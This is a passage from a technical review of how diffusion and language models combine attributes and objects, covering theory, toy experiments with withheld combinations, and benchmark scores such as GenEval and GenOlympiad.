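### Combinations that exist but are hard to sample

A style such as "oil painting" affects every pixel, so it has no region of its own. Bradley and colleagues therefore extended the theory to features. The formula $p_1 p_2 / p_b$ defines the right combination if some smooth, reversible recoding of pictures makes the distributions meet the requirement, even if nobody knows what that recoding is. The recoding multiplies every density at a given picture by the same factor. In the formula, one of these factors cancels, leaving the single factor that a density should have, whereas the plain product $p_1 p_2$ would contain it twice.

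A simple recoding of the colour channels separates red and yellow, so by this argument they should combine after all, but noise can prevent it. A diffusion model adds equal noise in every direction of pixel space, and most recodings stretch some directions more than others. Only rotations and reflections keep the noise equal. With any other recoding, the right combination exists among clean pictures, but the sum of the noised scores may lead the sampler to a different result.

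Bradley and colleagues prove how bad this can get with an example that closely matches red and yellow squares. Imagine a picture with two places. One distribution puts a red square in either place with equal probability, and the other does the same with a yellow square. The right combination has four equally probable outcomes, two with the squares in different places and two with both in the same place. But yellow contains red, so a noisy yellow square resembles a noisy red one more closely when they are in the same place. At noise level $\sigma$, each same-place outcome is more probable than each different-place one by a factor of about

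$$M \approx e^{1/\sigma^2}$$

This is about 3 at a noise level of 1, 55 at 0.5 and 67,000 at 0.3. The four outcomes become equal again only when almost no noise is left, and by then the sampler has put nearly every pair of squares in the same place. A network trained on coloured squares behaved this way, and always produced a single yellow square when asked for red and yellow.

Although each distribution changes smoothly as the noise falls, their combination can change arbitrarily abruptly. This complicates the remedy from Du and colleagues, who used the noised products as intermediate distributions for MCMC. In a small artificial test, random moves at zero noise recovered the right combination where the ordinary sampler failed. But in the CLEVR colour experiment, a sampler that added corrective random moves at each noise level also failed.

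### Errors in the learned scores

These proofs all assume exact scores. A trained network's scores are reliable only for the kinds of pictures it was trained on, and a new combination is by definition a different kind. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*.

Their cleanest test uses points in a plane and meets the factorized-conditionals requirement exactly. The background has variance 1 in both directions, one component has variance 10 horizontally, and the other has variance 10 vertically. The right combination has variance 10 in both directions, so many of its points are far out in both at once, and such points hardly occur in the training data. A second test uses the same components with a background of variance 10, which puts the right combination in the middle of the training data. The table gives the distance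 between the samples and the right distribution for networks trained on 10,000 points.

| Right combination | Exact scores | Learned scores | Learned scores with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common in training | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Rare in training | 0.11 | 0.39 | 2.82 |

Skreta and colleagues derived the correction assuming that the scores are exact. When the conditionals factorize, there is nothing to correct, so the correction's weights reflect only the network's errors. Copying the highly weighted samples then makes those errors much worse.

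Soiffer and colleagues also trained a network on pictures of living rooms. They asked it for a couch with a painting, which occupy different parts of the room, or a couch with a coffee table, which both need floor space. When rooms with both objects were common in training, the ordinary sampler usually produced the couch and painting together but often failed to produce the couch and table together, and the correction helped with both pairs. When such rooms made up under 2% of the training pictures, the couch or painting often appeared without the other. The couch and table never appeared together in the samples shown, and the pictures were badly warped.

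Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that in settings like this, no change to the sampler can efficiently produce the right combination. Run A differs in ways that may explain why several objects appeared together there, although no training picture had more than one. Bradley and colleagues trained on 1.55 million one-object pictures, against 2,000 for each kind of room, and their scenes are simpler. A network that looks only at the area around each object would also be little affected by the whole picture being new.

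### Local scores

Arwen Bradley followed up this last possibility in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025), which studied joint conditioning, where a single network receives all the requested locations together. The networks were trained on CLEVR scenes with one to three objects and differed in how they received the locations. The figures give the largest number of objects for which each network at least sometimes succeeded.

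| Location labels | Standard network | Network forced to be local |
|---|---|---|
| A grid marking every object | 7 | – |
| A grid marking one random object | 2 | 9 |
| A list of every object's coordinates | 3 | 9 |

The grid and the list contain the same locations, but only the grid let a standard network handle more than the three objects it had seen. Bradley found that in this network, the score at each pixel depended mainly on nearby pixels and nearby requested locations. In the two networks that failed, the score also depended on distant locations or barely responded to any. This locality is the joint-conditioning version of factorized conditionals, and Bradley proves the two equivalent. Building locality into the network repaired both failures, which is good evidence that it is a cause of success.

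SDXL doesn't limit each word's influence to a separate part of the picture. When Bradley gave it a prompt that assigned a horse, a dog and a cat to different places, each word had nearly the same influence everywhere, and SDXL rarely put all three animals in the right places. Bradley then looked for a similar separation in the network's internal features. If it were complete, the effects of an animal and an art style would be at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of zero. The average was 0.27–0.33 between different categories and 0.41–0.47 within a category, so the separation is only partial.

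### The same formula for text

Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, apply the formula to language models by combining their next-token probabilities. Positions in the text take the place of pixels, so the requirement is that at most one specialised model differs from the base model at any position. In a toy test, one model copied text but changed every A to B, another changed every C to D, and their composition made both changes perfectly.

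Kumar and colleagues then composed two versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, one specialised in mathematics and one in coding. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the composition scored 41.2%, compared with 50.2% for the mathematics version and 3.2% for the base model. On the coding test HumanEval+, it scored 30.5%, compared with 24.4% for the coding version. These tests mostly require one skill at a time, so they measure whether the composition keeps each skill but give little evidence about whether a single text can meet two demands at once. With more than two specialised models, the quality of the text fell sharply, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to instability around where the text should end.

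Kumar and colleagues give combining two writing styles as a harder case. Both styles affect the same words, so the formula could work only if they affect separate features in some more abstract representation of the text.

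## Combinations withheld from training

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) report that Stable Diffusion 2.1 can draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours, but when prompted for an unusually coloured panda, it tended to colour the background or the lighting instead. They suspect that its training data had no pandas in other colours. To test an explanation like this, researchers have to control which combinations are in the training data.

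### Why commercial models cannot settle the question

Companies rarely publish the training data of their image models, so a user who gets a good picture of a purple panda can't tell whether the model combined "purple" with "panda" or had been trained on pictures of purple pandas. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make this objection to GenEval and similar benchmarks, whose scores cannot distinguish generalization from retrieval of familiar patterns.

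Even public data is hard to search for combinations. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, wanted to know how often phrases like "two dogs" occur in the captions of LAION-2B, a public collection used to train many image models. Simple word matching was too noisy, so they had a language model read a 5% sample of the captions that contained number words. Captions also omit details that the images show, so a network may be trained on a picture of a red car captioned only "our new car".

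With a small artificial dataset, researchers can generate every picture, label it exactly and withhold whichever combinations they like. Training is also quick (about five hours for Jeong and colleagues), so they can repeat it with different combinations withheld.

### Eight shapes on a cube

Okawa and colleagues rendered 5,000 tiny pictures, each with a single object that was a circle or a triangle, large or small, and red or blue. They trained a diffusion model on these pictures with joint conditioning, giving the network three codes, one for each property, so there was no text encoder that could mix up the properties.

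The eight possible combinations form the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two that differ in only one property. Okawa and colleagues call this a concept graph. The distance between two combinations is the number of properties in which they differ. The network trained on four corners, and the other four were withheld:

| Distance from the nearest training combination | Combinations |
|---|---|
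| 0 (in training) | large red circle, large red triangle, small red circle, large blue circle |
| 1 | small red triangle, large blue triangle, small blue circle |
| 2 | small blue triangle |

One passage in the paper lists a small blue circle among the training combinations instead of the small red one. This must be a mistake, because it would leave no withheld combination at distance 2.

After each epoch, or pass through the training data, Okawa and colleagues generated 50 pictures of each combination and had simple classifiers check the three properties. The network got rough shapes and sizes right by the 4th epoch, but until about the 10th it drew nearly everything in red, the colour of three of the four training combinations. Around the 20th epoch it began to draw the distance-1 combinations in blue, and around the 40th it suddenly became able to draw the small blue triangle. By the end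 it could draw all four withheld combinations. When Okawa and colleagues added background colour as a fourth property, the network again learned the combinations in order of distance, which now went up to 3.

Joint conditioning can therefore produce combinations that were certainly absent from training. Learning to produce them can take much longer than fitting the training data, and anyone who stopped training this network at the 20th epoch would have concluded that it could not draw a small blue triangle.

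A follow-up, *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), found that testing with ordinary prompts can underestimate what a network can do. Partway through training, two special prompting methods already produced a withheld combination of "blue" and "small" when the normal labels did not. Similarly, Baek and colleagues got FLUX to draw objects it had left out by shifting its internal key vectors, without retraining.

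### Why accuracy rises suddenly

A picture of a small blue triangle counts as correct only if its size, colour and shape are all right. Under the independence baseline, the three separate success rates multiply. If each rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, success on the combination rises from 12.5% to 34% to 73%. Steady progress on each property can therefore look like a late jump on the combination.

Okawa and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of learning. Suppose that there are $n$ skills and that the network has a probability $p$ of acquiring each one at every time step. It never forgets a skill. The probability that it has all of them after $t$ steps is

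$$P(n) = \left(1 - (1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With $p = 0.1$, the formula gives:

| Steps | One skill | All three skills |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 7% |
| 10 | 65% | 28% |
| 20 | 88% | 68% |
| 30 | 96% | 88% |

The delay grows slowly with the number of skills. Reaching a 90% chance takes 22 steps for one skill, 32 for three and 42 for eight. Okawa and colleagues suggest that this multiplication may partly explain why large neural networks sometimes seem to gain abilities abruptly.

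However, the formula explains only part of what happened with the shapes. The network had learned shape and size well before colour, so towards the end its accuracy on the small blue triangle was nearly the same as its accuracy on colour alone. Multiplying the colour accuracy by shape and size accuracies that are both close to one cannot produce a jump. The formula also treats "make it blue" as a single skill that works on everything once learned, but this network could draw blue versions of the nearer combinations about 20 epochs before it could draw a small blue triangle.

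### How many combinations are enough

Okawa and colleagues trained their network on half of the possible combinations. Sethi and colleagues varied this share. In one set of experiments, they used four or eight shapes and eight or sixteen colours, and always trained on about 15,000 pictures. Every shape and every colour appeared in training. A generated picture counted as correct only if both its shape and its colour were right.

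| Average number of colours seen with each shape | Success on withheld combinations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 38–42% |
| 4 | 59–100% |
| 6 or more | 100% |

When a model trains on few combinations, its results depend heavily on chance. In the setting that averaged 38%, the standard deviation between three training runs was also 38 points. Adding combinations consistently improved results, even when that meant fewer pictures of each, whereas adding pictures of the same combinations did not.

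The results for shape and position show most clearly that the network's difficulty is in combining properties. It got both properties right essentially every time on training combinations, so the independence baseline for withheld combinations is about 100%. After training on a quarter of the combinations, it still got position right 98% of the time on withheld ones, but shape only 13% of the time. Shape accuracy on withheld combinations rose to 55% with half of the combinations in training and to 100% with three-quarters.

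The network failed on one pair of properties, shape and number of objects. Even after seeing three-quarters of the combinations, it drew the right shape in only 10% of withheld cases. In 79% of the pictures, objects touched and merged into one blob.

At the same three-quarters coverage, a network given size, position, shape and colour together got all four right in every withheld combination, but only while each value was within its training range. When Sethi and colleagues requested a position slightly outside that range, the network missed the position and drew the right shape just 32% of the time, although the shapes were familiar. An out-of-range value for one condition can therefore cause errors in another, though colour accuracy stayed at 100%.

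Jeong and colleagues tested a case much closer to the red cube and the blue ball. Each of their pictures contained a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours, which gives 100 colour pairs. They withheld 10, 30, 50 or 80 of these pairs from training but kept every colour in use for both shapes. Accuracy stayed high on the training pairs but fell on the withheld pairs as they withheld more. Larger training sets helped but did not eliminate the drop. Most errors were near misses, such as a purple object that came out closer to red or blue.

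Colours were the easiest to recombine in the experiments. Numbers of objects were harder, and the relative positions of objects were hardest.

Poor text encoding can't explain all of these failures. Jeong and colleagues gave the network separate labels for the two colours. They also tried a fixed encoder trained to keep the labels distinct, which helped an older type of network only marginally and a newer one somewhat more. Accuracy still fell as they withheld more pairs from training. Cleaner text vectors corrected many of Stable Diffusion's colour errors, but the image network also has to learn that any colour can go with any object.

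### When the network learns the wrong rule

Okawa and colleagues also chose a training set designed to mislead: a large red circle, a large red triangle, a large blue circle and a small blue triangle. The only small object was a triangle. When they asked for small red or small blue circles, the network drew small triangles.

The code for "small" could mean a small object of any shape or a small triangle. Both meanings fit the training pictures equally well, so training would not have penalised the network for using the second.

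Further training did not fix this. Adding large blue triangles had no effect on the small circles, as expected, since those pictures contain no small objects. Adding one of the missing small circles overwrote what the network had already learned about other combinations, although it should have been more useful than adding the triangles.

The pattern of missing combinations doesn't fully determine the outcome, though. Okawa and colleagues made mirrored versions of this training set and of the original one by swapping which values were common. Two of the four new versions failed in the same way and two succeeded.

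The network can also fail because relevant training examples are rare. With the original training set, about ten pictures of large blue circles were enough for it to begin learning to change colours. It needed more pictures of large red triangles to learn to change shapes, and made little progress with fewer. It needed more of these pictures for withheld combinations than for training combinations.

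Missing labels also cause failures. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, repeated the shapes test but randomly dropped each label from 10% of the training examples. The model then failed on several withheld combinations, even though the researchers supplied every label when generating the pictures. Replacing exact values with coarse categories, such as "red" for a precise shade, also made the results less reliable. Ordinary captions both leave out attributes and describe them in coarse categories.

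Farid and colleagues also found that diffusion models, which predict continuous numbers, handled withheld combinations much better than MaskGIT, an image model that predicts discrete tokens. When they replaced MaskGIT's discrete predictions with continuous ones and kept the rest of the design similar, most of the gap closed. Most language models also predict discrete tokens, so this difference may matter for unfamiliar label combinations in text.

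### Joint and composed conditioning on pairs of digits

All the experiments so far gave the network every label at once. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *OOD Generalization as a Bifurcation Problem*, compared this with composed conditioning on the same withheld combinations. Each picture shows two handwritten digits side by side, with one label for the left digit and one for the right. They trained a diffusion model and a flow-matching model on a restricted set of pairs, then tested both on eight pairs absent from training, such as 2 with 8 and 5 with 5. For composed conditioning, they used Composable Diffusion's formula with one condition for each digit.

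A classifier read each half of the picture, and an error in either digit counted as a failure.

| Model | Conditioning | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Joint | 323 | 13.5% |
| Diffusion | Composed | 171 | 7.1% |
| Flow matching | Joint | 158 | 6.6% |
| Flow matching | Composed | 99 | 4.1% |

The rates assume 300 pictures for each of the eight pairs, or 2,400 in all. The 300 in the paper's caption can't be the total, although the wording allows it, because there were 323 errors. With 2,400 pictures, the table implies joint accuracies of 86.5% and 93.4%, which are close enough to the 87.2% and 94.2% given elsewhere in the paper to support this assumption.

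Composing removed 47% of the diffusion model's errors and 37% of the flow-matching model's. The diffusion model's hardest pair was 2 with 8, where its error rate fell from 25% to 9%. For 5 with 5, it fell only from 17% to 12%.

This is a favourable case for composing, because each digit has its own half of the picture. That comes close to the factorized conditionals under which Bradley and colleagues proved that adding scores works. A colour and its object share the same pixels, so the result may not carry over to them. The study reports no success rate for a single digit, so the success rate for pairs can't be compared with the rate expected if the two digits succeeded independently.

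Because composing two digits takes three network runs per step instead of two, Doan and colleagues also tried composing for only a short part of the sampling process and using joint conditioning for the rest. For the diffusion model, the best choice was to compose during the first 15% of the steps, which raised accuracy from 87.2% to 92.5% and took an average of 2.15 runs per step. Composing throughout gives 92.9% according to the error table, so the early steps seem to provide most of the benefit.

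For flow matching, the best window ran from 10% to 25% of the way through and added at most 1.1 points, while composing throughout added about 2.5. Doan and colleagues found these windows by trying many positions and scoring them on the withheld pairs, so the gains at the best positions are probably somewhat inflated, and the 1.1 points could be largely due to chance.

Doan and colleagues' explanation doesn't fit their diffusion result well. They say that joint and composed conditioning give nearly identical estimates at the beginning and end of sampling and diverge sharply in between, so composing should matter only in the middle. Yet the best window for diffusion starts at the first step. Their plots of the divergence are for the flow-matching model, whose best window does start later, so the description may not apply to diffusion. Small differences at the start may also matter more than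 large ones later, because every later step builds on them. Consistent with this, Chefer and colleagues found that the later steps do not change where objects are.

### Colour pairs withheld from every digit

*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of the ten handwritten digits in four digit colours on four background colours. Of the 160 combinations, 120 were used in training and 40 were withheld. The withheld combinations were four colour pairs, such as cyan on deep red, across all ten digits. The network therefore never saw any cyan digit on a deep red background, which makes the test stricter than withholding only a cyan 7 on that background.

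However, the published results don't test joint conditioning on separate labels. Each of the 120 training combinations had a single label, so there were no separate labels for "cyan" and "deep red" to combine. Instead, Wang and colleagues gave their method one example picture of the withheld combination. The method follows the network's unconditional score from that picture to find typical pictures nearby, then multiplies simple distributions centred on three of them.

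They measured how realistic the new pictures were and how much of the variety among other real examples the pictures covered, then combined the two into one number. The method reached 63%, or 76% after a small amount of further training on its own output. Using the closest training label reached 6.5%, and adding the scores for the three closest labels reached 5.3%, so whole combinations that resemble the target are evidently poor substitutes for its parts.

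The network's scores thus contain information that helps build new combinations, but the example picture already showed the right digit and both colours. The same split of 120 and 40 combinations would make a good test of joint conditioning if someone retrained the network with three separate labels. The result is hard to predict from Sethi and colleagues' experiments, because training on three-quarters of the combinations was enough for their colours and shapes, but here each digit colour appears with only three backgrounds.

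### From toy data to real pictures

Some of these findings hold for more realistic pictures. Okawa and colleagues trained a network on 15,000 photographs of faces, labelled by gender, smile and hair colour. It again tended to learn nearer combinations before more distant ones, though it learned one withheld combination before some of the training ones. They attribute this to the dataset containing more women than men. Jeong and colleagues rendered scenes with pairs of everyday objects, such as a dog and a couch, and withheld some of the pairs. When prompted for a withheld pair, the network often drew just one object, much as Stable Diffusion does. When they replaced the simple labels with sentences encoded by CLIP, accuracy still fell as they withheld more colour pairs.

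Toy experiments can show that a network can produce a combination absent from its training data. They can also identify causes, because researchers can change one feature of the training data and keep the rest fixed. For example, using the word "small" only for triangles in the training data can make a network draw triangles when asked for small circles. No study of a finished commercial model could show that effect so directly.

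Six colours per shape were enough for a network that drew one flat object on a blank background, but this is weak evidence of how many colours of panda Stable Diffusion would need in its training data. In a large model's training data, common words such as "red" occur with thousands of objects, which should make them easier to recombine, while many rarer attributes occur with only one or two. The model's training captions are also incomplete, and its pictures contain far more than the prompt mentions. Okawa and colleagues compare their use of simple shapes to neuroscientists' use of mice and fruit flies, which produces hypotheses about the human brain that researchers then have to test on people.

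## How often current models satisfy a whole prompt

Commercial and open image models have become much better at attribute binding since 2023. When a prompt names two objects and a colour for each, the best models now usually get both colours right. They still fail on most prompts that also specify numbers and positions. The longest record of this progress comes from GenEval, the automatic test that produced several of the FLUX and SDXL scores above.

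### How GenEval checks two colours

GenEval has 553 prompts of six kinds, ranging from a single object to two objects in given positions. For the 100 binding prompts, Ghosh and colleagues randomly combined everyday objects with basic colours, which gives requests such as "a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave". The program checks each picture as follows:

1. An object detector looks for a bus and a microwave and traces their outlines. If either is missing, the picture fails.
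2. The program crops the picture to the bus and paints everything outside its outline grey.
3. CLIP compares the result with "a photo of a green bus", "a photo of a red bus" and so on, and picks the closest caption.
4. The program does the same for the microwave. The picture passes only if both colours are right.

CLIP is bad at matching colours to objects, but the cropping leaves only one object, so there is nothing to mix up. Ghosh and colleagues measured how much this matters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On binding prompts, the kappa between CLIP's verdicts and people's was 0.01 without the cropping and the grey background, and 0.49 with both. Between one person and another, it was 0.65.

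### Binding scores since 2023

The table compares each model's score for one coloured object with its score for two. The last column is the independence baseline, which here is the one-object score squared. The first four rows come from Ghosh and colleagues. The rest come from *LLaDA-Image* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which collects published scores and leaves out any that relied on rewritten prompts.

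| Model | One coloured object | Two coloured objects | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| SDXL | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| DeepFloyd IF-XL | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| LLaDA-Image | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

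In 2023, models could colour one object well but rarely two. Qwen-Image and LLaDA-Image now colour two correctly about as often as they would if success on one object didn't affect success on the other. Some recent models still fall short of that. Qwen-Image 2512, a later version of Qwen-Image, scored 0.90 on one object but only 0.66 on two. Independent success on each object would give 0.81 (0.90 × 0.90).

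The 2023 results hint at what improved binding. DeepFloyd's binding score again rose with the size of its image network, from 0.14 to 0.17 to 0.35, although all three sizes use the same text encoder. Longer training did little for Stable Diffusion 1, whose five successive versions scored between 0.05 and 0.10. Stable Diffusion 2, which has a new text encoder, scored 0.15.

Few of these combinations seem to exist as ready-made pictures. Ghosh and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a large public collection of images, for the closest match to each prompt, and the pictures they found had a binding score of 0.00. They searched with CLIP, which may have missed some matches, but photographs of blue cows are rare. A model that scores 0.84 on such prompts is therefore probably combining colours and objects rather than reproducing whole pictures from its training data. The evidence isn't conclusive, because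 developers increasingly train on synthetic pictures too, and these can show any combination.

T2I-CompBench, the other long-running test, covers textures and shapes as well as colours. An automatic judge scores the pictures, and the results are average scores rather than shares of correct pictures. The first four rows below come from *Infinity and Beyond* (Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues, 2025), which tested six models. The last two come from *EvoGen-Harness* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

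| Model | Colour | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| SDXL | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Infinity-8B | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Shape binding has improved too, but it remains well behind colour binding. Instead of using diffusion, Infinity-8B builds a picture from coarse to fine by predicting codes, somewhat as a language model predicts words. It scored 0.765 on GenEval's binding prompts, close to its baseline of 0.785. Farid and colleagues had found that a model predicting discrete tokens handled withheld combinations badly, but Infinity's results suggest that such models can still bind attributes well on ordinary test prompts.

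### An automatic judge that fell behind

GenEval's scores now understate how good the models are. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people check pictures from eight models for all 553 original GenEval prompts. Three people judged each picture, and their majority verdict was used. The scores below cover all six kinds of prompt. If developers had trained a model to work with rewritten prompts, Kamath and colleagues also tested it on longer versions that a language model might produce.

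| Model | GenEval's scorer | People | People, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | – |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 92.8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 95.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 96.7% |

The scorer's results were within about three points of people's judgment for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini on the original prompts. It also ranked Gemini below Qwen-Image, although people rated Gemini slightly higher.

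The likely cause is the object detector, which was trained on COCO's photographs of everyday scenes. Newer models draw objects in ways those photographs rarely show. In one example, the detector missed a correctly drawn dining table. In another, it mistook a toothbrush above a bus for a bird.

Some or all of Qwen-Image's apparent binding errors may be the scorer's mistakes. If a model drew every colour correctly but the scorer wrongly rejected 12% of the objects, the model would score 0.88 on one coloured object and about 0.77 on two, the same as Qwen-Image's scores. The match with the baseline is still evidence that the second colour causes little extra trouble.

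Kamath and colleagues don't report human ratings for binding alone, but the overall failure rate sets a lower limit on Gemini's binding accuracy. With rewritten prompts, only 3.3% of Gemini's pictures failed. Even if every failure had been on a binding prompt, Gemini would have got about 80% of the binding prompts right. Giving two objects different colours is therefore no longer a hard test for the best models.

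### Three to ten elements

Kamath and colleagues wrote a harder test, GenEval 2, with 800 prompts, 100 at each length from 3 to 10 elements. An element is an object, an attribute, a number or a relation. "Two metal toys" has three elements, and "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. One of the longest prompts describes seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants.

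A program filled in the templates at random from 40 objects, 18 colours, materials and patterns, the numbers from two to seven, and nine relations. The only restriction was that verbs such as "chasing" had to link two animals. Most of the longer prompts therefore describe scenes that nobody has photographed.

People checked half of the prompts element by element, with one person for each picture. A picture passed only if every element was right.

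| Skill | SDXL | FLUX.1-dev | Qwen-Image | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 74% | 88% | 99% | 99% |
| Attributes | 42% | 68% | 86% | 91% |
| Numbers | 29% | 56% | 70% | 70% |
| Positions | 16% | 37% | 60% | 70% |
| Verbs | 29% | 44% | 71% | 87% |
| All elements | 45.3% | 67.0% | 82.0% | 84.4% |
| Whole prompts | 4.3% | 15.3% | 26.8% | 31.0% |

The two best models now almost never omit a whole object, at least with up to three kinds of object. FLUX.1-dev, an older model, lost objects steadily as its prompts grew from two kinds to six. Attributes are fairly accurate, though Kamath and colleagues found that many of the remaining errors put an attribute on the wrong object. Numbers and positions are the main weakness, as they were for the small networks that Jeong and colleagues trained.

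Models fail to satisfy a whole prompt far more often than they get an individual element wrong. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts did best, satisfying the whole prompt in 35.8% of its pictures.

### Accumulating errors or interference

Low scores on whole prompts don't by themselves show that the conditions interfere with one another, so they need comparing with the independence baseline. Because GenEval 2 has equally many prompts of each length, the baseline for the whole test is

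$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{n=3}^{10} p^n$$

where $p$ is the success rate per element and $n$ the number of elements.

| Model | Rate per element | Baseline for whole prompts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 35.8% | 31.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0% | 30.5% | 26.8% |
| BAGEL | 71.7% | 15.1% | 16.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 67.0% | 10.9% | 15.3% |

Gemini and Qwen-Image are slightly below the baseline, so most of their failures on whole prompts are what we would expect from ordinary errors adding up. If combining conditions made these models much less accurate, as it did with Stable Diffusion 2.1, their measured rates would be far below the baseline.

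The results for each length are less reassuring.

| Elements | Gemini, measured | Gemini, baseline | Qwen-Image, measured | Qwen-Image, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 60% | 58% | 55% |
| 4 | 58% | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| 5 | 42% | 43% | 40% | 37% |
| 6 | 36% | 36% | 34% | 30% |
| 7 | 18% | 31% | 10% | 25% |
| 8 | 20% | 26% | 20% | 20% |
| 9 | 12% | 22% | 4% | 17% |
| 10 | 4% | 18% | 2% | 14% |

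Each measured figure is based on about 50 pictures, so single rows are unreliable, but both models show the same pattern. On prompts with up to six elements, they do as well as the baseline or slightly better. On prompts with seven to ten, Gemini averages 13.5% against a baseline of 24%, and Qwen-Image averages 9% against 19%. The small shortfall in the overall score comes entirely from these longer prompts.

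Long prompts might do worse because they contain a different mix of elements. We can check this by multiplying Gemini's separate success rates for objects, attributes, numbers, positions and verbs. For the prompt about the flamingos, the sheep and the croissants, the product is 22%, far above the 4% measured for ten-element prompts. Crowding is a plausible cause, since that picture has to fit in thirteen things. If errors are independent, a 4% success rate on ten elements corresponds to about 72% on each one. By the standard used for the earlier cases, Gemini's performance on individual conditions degrades on long prompts but does not collapse.

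The comparison is less exact when elements differ in difficulty, and the baseline can be too high or too low. If one element succeeds 99% of the time and another 70%, independently, both succeed 69.3% of the time, but squaring their average gives 71.4%. Using the average therefore makes the baseline slightly too high when a prompt mixes easy and hard elements.

Differences in difficulty between whole prompts, as on *ComplexIF*, have the opposite and potentially much larger effect. Suppose a model gets 90% of elements right on easy prompts and 44% on hard ones, with equally many of each. Its average is 67%, the same as FLUX.1-dev's. For prompts with five elements, that average gives a baseline of 13.5%, but the model would succeed on 30% of prompts, nearly all of them easy. Such differences probably explain why FLUX.1-dev exceeds its baseline, and they may also hide some interference in the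 stronger models.

People also scored the elements inside full prompts rather than one at a time, so the 84.4% already includes any interference between them.

### Harder tests from 2026

Tests of newer models now focus less on colours and more on what those models still get wrong. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, tested four commercial models on 48 descriptions of real photographs. A language model had picked these as the hardest of about 7,000. One model wrote a checklist for each picture and another applied it, and no person checked the results.

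Gemini 3 Pro Image (also called Nano Banana Pro) scored 84.8 out of 100 and FLUX.2 scored 82.3. Both most often failed on requests for exact numbers, with nine such errors for Gemini and eight for FLUX.2. Wrongly attached attributes were not among the most common errors for any of the four models, although Hunyuan 3.0 gave one of the three buildings in a scene the wrong wall colour. Omission, an older problem, was still common in Ideogram 3.0, which left out a requested element 24 times.

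The hardest recent test is *GenOlympiad*, by Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), with 801 prompts averaging 199 words. One requires 23 dice that add up to 131, and another requires a compass whose needle points at the setting sun. An automatic judge first checks easy questions, such as whether there are any dice, then draws boxes or lines on the picture to check the hard requirements. The strict score is the percentage of prompts for which a picture meets every requirement. The judge agreed with people on 95.3% of individual questions.

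| System | Strict score |
|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 40.5 |

These scores show steady progress, but they don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Hu and colleagues kept a prompt only if five strong models had done badly enough on it, so the selection itself lowered the scores. Many of the prompts also require arithmetic or knowledge of physics, which makes them a poor measure of binding. The judge excludes pictures it can't read clearly. This happened more often with weaker models, so their scores may be too high.

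The last system in the table is a language model that draws the picture by writing a web page. In a program, the instruction that draws a cube can also set its colour, so the colour is unlikely to end up on another object. Writing code also lets the model calculate a sum before drawing it. Despite these advantages, the system failed on most of the prompts. Its pictures were also less attractive. An automatic judge gave them 4.61 out of 10, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

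### Rewriting the prompt

Many image systems have a language model expand the user's prompt before the image model receives it. On GenOlympiad, having OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol expand the prompts raised GPT-Image-2.5's strict score from 14.9 to 33.0. Hu and colleagues also ran GPT-Image-2.5 a second time without prompt expansion, which gives an idea of how much its scores vary by chance.

| Type of prompt | Original prompt | Second run | Rewritten prompt |
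|---|---|---|---|
| Results the model has to work out | 6.5 | 10.4 | 55.8 |
| Readable text | 30.4 | 25.6 | 62.2 |
| Quantities and measurements | 13.2 | 12.7 | 24.3 |
| Scenes contrary to common sense | 23.0 | 18.4 | 33.0 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4 | 16.5 | 12.5 |
| All nine types | 14.9 | 14.2 | 33.0 |

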